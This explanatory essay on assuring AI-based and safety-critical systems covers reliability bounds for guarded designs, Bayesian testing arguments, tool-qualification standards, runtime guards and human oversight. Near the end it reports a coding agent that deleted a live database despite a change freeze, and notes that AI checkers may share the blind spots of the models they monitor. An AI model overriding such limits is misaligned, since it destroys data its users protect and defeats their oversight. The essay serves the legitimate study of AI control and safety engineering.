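If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the guard is imperfect, the result is at most

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

This multiplication would be wrong if B were another complex system that failed on 1 demand in 100. The two might fail on the same difficult demands, and if B failed on every demand that A did, they would fail together on 1 demand in 1,000.

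The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. Either the guard has no faults and stops all of A's failures, or it has a fault and may let them all through. If it does let them all through, the risk is 1 in 1,000 on every demand for as long as the design is in use.

#### What qualifies

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, carefully analysed component. The evidence would include a formal specification, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests with no failures. A guard that compares the gap with the stopping distance may be simple enough. If the guard fails even once in its final tests, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace it.

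A learned verifier that misses 10% of defects is certainly imperfect, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is A's failure rate, the same as without the verifier. The verifier may still prevent many accidents, but to claim a benefit, engineers have to measure how often it and A fail together. A small network might qualify for a p_B below 1 if someone proved the required property for every input it can receive, but a proof about small regions around some test images would not be enough.

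Even with a proof, the guard depends on its specification and its sensors. If it relies on the same learned perception as A, both can fail when that perception misses a car. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor method of filtering sensor readings. The aircraft had no separate backup for that method.

#### Uncertainty about the two numbers

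Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and multiplying the best estimates can give too low a result. Suppose that the company that built both systems is equally likely to be good or careless at this kind of work. If it is good, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002; if it is careless, they are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are 1/1,000 and 1/100, as before, but the average of the products is

(0.0002 × 0.002 + 0.0018 × 0.018) / 2 = 0.0000164,

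which is 64% more than 1/100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason to link the two estimates is concern about a fault that affects both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. They therefore set aside a probability C that such a fault exists and assume that it always makes both systems fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are now average estimates for the case without a common fault. With C at 1 in 100,000, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Even if engineers improved both of the other numbers to 1 in 10,000, the total would remain slightly above 1 in 100,000. C sets a floor here, as the invisible defects did for the group of verifiers.

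In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge, but its commands weren't reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health. Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accidents of modern aircraft resulted from errors in verifying the software against its requirements. The failures came from the requirements, which suggests that C deserves more attention than the other two numbers.

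Another approach is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which Littlewood and Rushby credit to Littlewood and Povyakalo. If engineers are 95% confident that p_A is below 1/1,000 and 90% confident that p_B is below 1/100, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 1/100,000. This holds regardless of how the two estimates are linked. But it doesn't show how bad the risk is if the remaining doubt, of up to 15%, is justified.

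### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayes' rule lets them use that knowledge. But a full calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify so many numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend and make the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

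Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the point that people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. Suppose that an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 1% means that it always fails, and the overall probability of failure is

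0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011.

The expert's doubt contributes ten times as much to this figure as the claimed failure rate does.

Testing rules out the most extreme possibility at once, because a system that always fails would fail its first test. Suppose that engineers are 95% confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. If it does have a fault, let x be the probability that the fault stays hidden for n hours. The probability that it stays hidden during the test and then causes a failure in the next n hours is x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4, when x is 1/2. The most worrying fault is therefore one with an even chance of surviving the test. For such a fault, the probability of a failure in the next n hours is

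(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 1.3%.

After n hours without failure, someone with no prior opinion would have to put the chance of failure at 50%. For the engineers, who were already at least 95% sure of no failure before the test, the same method gives a worst case of 3.6% over the next 10n hours. This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that, with such prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. But the test raises the engineers' confidence only from 95% to 96.4%, so most of that confidence comes from whatever justified the 95%.

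An AI verifier's pass could provide part of that justification. Suppose the component with a 20% chance of a defect can fail only because of that defect. If the verifier misses 10% of such defects, a pass followed by n hours of testing without failure leaves at most a 0.65% chance of a failure in the next n hours. If it misses 46%, the figure is 2.9%. The testing doesn't correct the developer's mistake about the miss rate, so the result is still wrong by a factor of more than four.

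#### Use with self-driving cars

Nobody can claim that a pedestrian detector is perfect, so assessors start from a belief that the car's failure rate is probably below some limit. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares how many failure-free miles are needed to make a claim with 95% confidence, with and without such a prior belief. If the prior belief is already fairly strong, the method could make the required testing feasible. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) is more cautious about extreme targets, which would require very strong prior beliefs and equally strong evidence to support them.

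Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to spread testing over a system's life. A fleet may run for a billion hours over its lifetime, but its first few vehicles might drive only 100,000 hours in their first year. With enough prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would support that first year of use, and each year without a failure would then support a larger deployment. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to relying on this approach when the confidence comes only from tests and accumulated driving. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the confidence needs a separate justification, and that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. They consider this ethical as long as the risk is acceptable at every stage.

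The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, and a software update or a new city can make that assumption false. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to such changes by including assessors' beliefs about how the old and new failure rates are related. It also allows for tests with a few failures. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since studied how driving before a change can support claims when there is little data from after it, and have done preliminary work on learned classifiers.

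A component's failure rate can also depend on conditions, which a single overall rate doesn't show. A detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians in daylight and 5.5% at dusk has an overall miss rate of 1% if one pedestrian in ten appears at dusk. If the cars switch to evening shifts and half of the pedestrians appear at dusk, the rate rises to 3% although the detector hasn't changed. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore uses Bayesian inference to estimate a separate failure probability for each type of situation. The test data must then cover each type separately. By the rule of thumb, 300 pedestrians detected without a miss in daylight support a miss rate below 1% there, and the engineers need another 300 at dusk to make the same claim about dusk.

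## Where safety engineers place AI verifiers

Developers seldom have such detailed figures for the tools they use to build and check a system. Under safety standards, engineers instead ask whether a mistake by the tool could put an error into the product or only leave an existing one undetected, and whether anybody checks the tool's output afterwards. The answers determine how much work goes into tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is good enough for a particular job. Engineers have qualified code generators, code analysers and test tools this way for decades, without assuming that any of them is perfect.

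### Qualifying a tool

In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C requires qualification only when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, describes the work at five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For the most critical flight software, the level depends on the tool's role:

| What the tool could do | Example with a language model | Level |
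|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the flight software | It rewrites code that nobody reviews | TQL-1 |
| Miss an error, while its result also justifies skipping other work | Its verdict replaces a code review, and the team drops some tests because of it | TQL-4 |
| Only miss an error | Its verdict replaces a code review, and all the tests go ahead | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's makers have to work about as rigorously as the makers of the flight software. At TQL-5, the users write down what the tool must do in their project and show by testing that it does, but they don't have to examine how it was built. The lighter treatment makes sense because an error the tool overlooks does harm only if every other check misses it too, so it is harder to justify if those checks tend to miss the same errors.

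The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 treats a tool that misses an error the same as one that inserts an error. If a tool could do either in a safety-related part, engineers estimate how likely they are to prevent or notice its mistake. If they have high confidence that they would, the tool needs no qualification. Medium confidence puts the tool in the second "tool confidence level" and low confidence puts it in the third, and both levels require qualification. For third-level tools used on the most safety-critical car functions, the standard recommends testing the tool itself or developing it according to a safety standard more strongly than relying on experience from earlier use.

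Suppose a language model writes tests for the program that turns a pedestrian detection into a braking command. If engineers compare every test with the requirements, and a conventional tool measures which code the tests run, neither standard is likely to require them to qualify the model. But wrong tests are easier to spot than missing ones. A list that links each requirement to its tests will show if a requirement has no test, but not if nobody tested what happens when a second pedestrian appears while the car is already braking.

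Suppose a language model reads the program and its verdict replaces the human review. The aviation rules assign the model the lightest level because it could only miss an error. ISO 26262 assigns it the strictest level if no later step is likely to catch what it misses. The levels differ because the aviation rules classify a tool by how it could cause harm, while ISO 26262 classifies it by whether anybody would notice its mistakes.

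Qualifying this model would be difficult even at TQL-5. Its users would have to state which errors it must find, and "everything a good reviewer would find" isn't a requirement they can test. By seeding code with defects, they could test for something narrower, such as whether it finds a certain kind of memory error. An older aviation standard, DO-178B, accepted only deterministic tools, whereas a language model may give different verdicts on the same code. The company that runs the model may also replace it with a new version, and the users' evidence applies only to the version they tested.

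Engineers can avoid most of these problems by giving the model a job whose result a conventional tool can check. If it writes a proof, for example, they need to qualify the proof checker but not the model.

### Guidance for AI components in late 2026

DO-330 and ISO 26262 were written for conventional tools and products. For products that contain machine learning, much of the aviation guidance is still in draft. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the committee's main document, ED-324/ARP6983, the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

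EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) asked for comments on the committee's draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication at a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting that month. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

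In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, was consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that it had proposed in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal allows controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. EASA has also released for comment a third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules).

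The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It sets out principles, such as separating systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, but doesn't give manufacturers a procedure for getting a particular network approved. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the existing safety standards to AI components and covers their data, testing and assurance arguments.

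Most of this guidance concerns AI inside the product. AI that helps engineers check a product is a separate issue, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as its own strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

### Simple guards around untrusted parts

Engineers can also design a system so that its safety depends as little as possible on AI, whether as a component or as a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They compare it to how engineers build critical systems around bought-in software of uncertain origin, assuming that it may fail and adding a separate part to limit the damage.

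The easiest case is a drone that must stay inside a set area. A learned system can fly it while a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the drone reaches the boundary, a conventional guidance system takes over. This conventional guard contains nothing learned, so engineers can assure it by established methods, and an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this arrangement. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

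A car on a public road is harder to guard. A simple radar system can brake for an obstacle ahead, but a US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

A crude guard can also intervene too often. Suppose the main system correctly classifies an object as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. To avoid this, the main system has to predict when the guard would brake and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre.

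Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a second learned system between the main system and the emergency brake. It could use different sensors or software and treat everything it detects as an unknown object with a safety margin around it. On detecting the box, it would change lanes before the emergency brake was needed. Nuclear power stations have a similar middle layer. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail.

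The strength of the safety argument depends on how engineers combine these parts:

| Arrangement | What safety depends on |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control, no guard | The learned parts |
| A simple guard with its own sensors | The guard, for the hazards it can detect |
| A guard that checks each action against what the main system perceives | The learned perception: if it misses a pedestrian, the guard knows nothing about that person |
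| The same action guard, with two different perception systems building a shared picture | The hope that both systems rarely miss the same thing |
| The previous arrangement plus the simple guard | The simple guard, which now has to intervene less often |

In the last arrangement, the learned layers don't need strong assurance. Engineers only have to show that these layers make emergency stops rare enough to be tolerable, and ordinary testing can support that claim. This seems a good place for an AI verifier, since its mistakes usually cause nothing worse than an unpleasant stop. But the learned layers are still the only protection against hazards the simple guard can't detect, such as a car approaching from the side.

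Adding sensors or perception systems doesn't help if the car combines their results badly. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software kept switching between their classifications of the victim, so it never determined where she was going. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the lidar classification alone alternated between "vehicle" and "other".

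A monitor can also warn engineers before a guard has to act. If the safety argument assumes the car keeps at least one metre away from pedestrians, the car can record every time it comes closer. Frequent violations may mean a dirty sensor if they come from one car, or a wrong safety argument if they come from the whole fleet. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for indicators of this kind.

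### Earning trust in the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their approach with the "trustworthiness" perspective, which holds that careful training, analysis and testing can justify confidence in the learned component itself. SMIRK's assurance case is an example because it relies on the detector's requirements, training data and tests. This approach may be the only option for perception, and a capable learned system can respond to danger earlier and more smoothly than a simple guard.

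The two views differ on how much credit engineers should give a learned system for doing well in tests. Suppose a car may fail on at most 1 demand in a million. If the learned system gets no credit, the guard has to meet that figure alone. If tests support the claim that the learned system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the guard only has to prevent 999 in 1,000 of those failures. That is much easier to test, although the tests have to use situations in which the learned system actually fails.

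Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that learned perception deserves much credit yet. Methods that guarantee robustness haven't scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and a robust detector can still be consistently wrong. They add that training sets are often so large that another AI system labels them. That system's mistakes then become the "correct" answers, and a test set labelled the same way may not reveal them.

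Another proposal is to license AI systems as authorities license pilots and drivers. Goodloe considers the idea reasonable, because many such jobs have a well-documented list of skills to test. But licences for people often also require a minimum age and supervised practice, sometimes for years. Researchers don't know what those requirements contribute to a person's judgement, let alone how to reproduce it in a neural network.

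Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take a harder line in a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They call aligning opaque AI systems an intractable problem and urge engineers to aim for the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They argue that training can suppress a language model's harmful and useless outputs only imperfectly, because there are so many individually rare defects. They would like regulators to encourage assurance cases for whole systems, beyond the "model cards" that describe a single model.

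They acknowledge that this is difficult when a language model performs most of the task. For tasks such as research or correspondence, a correct answer is hard to specify, so a checker will often need AI as well. They recommend research on AI checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". The second condition may be stricter than necessary. A checker that makes more mistakes than the builder can still be useful if it makes them on different tasks and someone has measured how many of the builder's defects it catches.

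### Language models as constrained assistants

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed using language models in many stages of development without relying on their judgement. The models may interpret camera images, draft specifications and suggest test scenarios, but they don't directly control the vehicle. A high-performance learned controller normally drives, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects a violation of the safety limits. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

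The proposal also changes what a perception component reports. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the component should give the supporting evidence, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which its classification is reliable. If it can't identify an object, it should report "unknown" so the planner can slow the vehicle instead of acting on a guess.

Before using a specification drafted by a language model, engineers should check its syntax, the consistency of its data types, whether any system could satisfy it, whether each part traces back to a requirement, and whether it fits the behaviour they observe. These checks would catch many careless errors. But the faulty specification for sorting, which omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, could pass all five. It is well formed, any correct sorting program satisfies it, and it comes directly from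 the requirement to sort. Zheng and colleagues describe a research agenda, so there is not yet experience with complete systems of this kind.

### Assurance cases that AI systems help to write

The distinction between inserting errors and missing them also applies to the assurance case. A language model that drafts the case could insert a claim that the evidence doesn't support. If it only looks for gaps in a case people have written, it may miss some or raise pointless objections, but it doesn't change the original argument.

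In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), Sivakumar and colleagues compared safety arguments written by GPT-4 with existing ones and judged GPT-4's moderately accurate. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues had a language model look for objections to the assurance cases of two systems. It found some that experts already knew and others that were new and plausible. An engineer can assess each objection, but a list of good objections doesn't show how many others the model missed.

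Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a method for assembling the case automatically, without relying on a language model to write it. The method stores each test result as a machine-readable record of the property, the measurement, its value, and the evidence and conditions behind it. Whenever a component changes, fixed rules combine these records, and an automated policy then allows or blocks deployment, a decision that traditionally requires a person's approval. A prototype blocked versions that violated the policy.

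The method applies its rules consistently, so its reliability depends on whether the rules are right. In one example, two image classifiers vote. The first scores 0.8 for robustness and the second 0.6, and Zhao suggests 0.6 as a conservative value for the pair. But suppose attackers alter 100 images. If the first classifier gets 20 of them wrong and the second gets 40 different ones wrong, both are right on only 40. If a split vote counts as a failure, the pair scores 0.4.

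In another example, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents counts as "truthful" if the documents are certified as accurate and its search function finds more than 90% of the relevant ones. Neither condition concerns the answer itself, so the system could still be labelled "truthful" if its language model received the right document and misreported it.

### Two kinds of independence

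Safety standards often require somebody other than the developer to do the checking. This organisational independence protects against pressure to meet a deadline or hide a bad result. Statistical independence means that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the builder's, and it protects against shared blind spots. A verifier can have one without the other:

| | The developer's own staff run the check | An outside organisation runs it |
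|---|---|---|
| The checker is a model from the same family as the builder | Neither kind | Organisational only |
| The checker is a conventional tool with different weaknesses | Statistical, for the faults it covers | Both, for the faults it covers |

AI companies often have neither when they check their own models. Anthropic has used Claude models to investigate and judge other Claude models before release. Its R&D automation index, from September 2026, also relies on ratings by the company's own models. Such ratings can be accurate, but the company has an interest in the result, and the raters may share the weaknesses of the systems they rate.

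Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see records that other outsiders can't, and could report findings that its managers would prefer to leave out. But if they used the company's models to search millions of pages of records, they could miss the same failures as the company's staff. They would need to check a sample of the records by other means, such as reading it themselves.

A company could also write a safety case before it trains a model, because a model can do damage during training and testing. The dependability perspective is easier to apply here than on the road, because much of the argument would concern network barriers, access rights and shutdown procedures, which are conventional parts that engineers know how to check. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. A simple barrier to outside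 connections could have prevented the incidents without anyone having to judge the models' intentions.

### What remains for people

Ghanem argues that even with better verifiers, people will still need to decide what the system should do, answer for the result, and stop the system. He reasons that every verifier checks against a stated requirement, and only the people responsible for the system are entitled to set that requirement. Under present rules, responsibility falls on people and organisations, although a country could change its laws. And if an attacker has corrupted the AI systems that check one another, only something outside them can be relied on to stop the system.

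None of this requires a person to approve every action. Ghanem would let AI systems work alone when mistakes do little harm, someone can quickly undo them, an independent check exists and an attacker can't influence the input. He applies this to software security:

| Task | Most freedom the AI system should have |
|---|---|
| Try random inputs on a program in an isolated test setup | Work alone and report afterwards |
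| Attack an isolated copy of a system | Act within limits set in advance, while a person can stop it |
| Add generated code that controls who can log in | Act only after a person approves the change |
| Interpret odd behaviour when an attacker may have shaped what looks normal | Advise a person, who decides |
| Change the specification, or replace a model that acts as a verifier | Draft at most: people decide |

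In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems performed such tasks without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Ghanem's framework is untested, and he leaves the exact thresholds to each organisation. He says physical systems would need separate treatment because their mistakes often can't be undone.

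Approval by a person is a weak safeguard if that person has stopped checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found this bias in experts as well as beginners and reported that training and instructions did little to prevent it. People were more vigilant when the machine's reliability varied. Decades earlier, Bainbridge had pointed out that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operators get for the rare cases in which they have to take over.

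A reviewer who approves every verdict of an accurate AI verifier is nearly always right but catches none of its mistakes, and the signatures look the same as a careful reviewer's. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the verifier with how often it is known to be wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a verifier that makes mistakes isn't providing oversight, whatever the official procedure requires. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be made aware of automation bias and be able to intervene.

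Written instructions to an AI system don't replace the ability to stop it. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The users restored the data from a backup. The agent's vendor then separated test data from live data, improved the tools for undoing changes, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

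Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. When a pedestrian steps into the road, for example, nobody has time to review the detector's output before the car brakes. A conventional guard has to act by itself, so the people responsible for the car must decide in advance how short a gap should trigger it and how many unnecessary stops they will accept.
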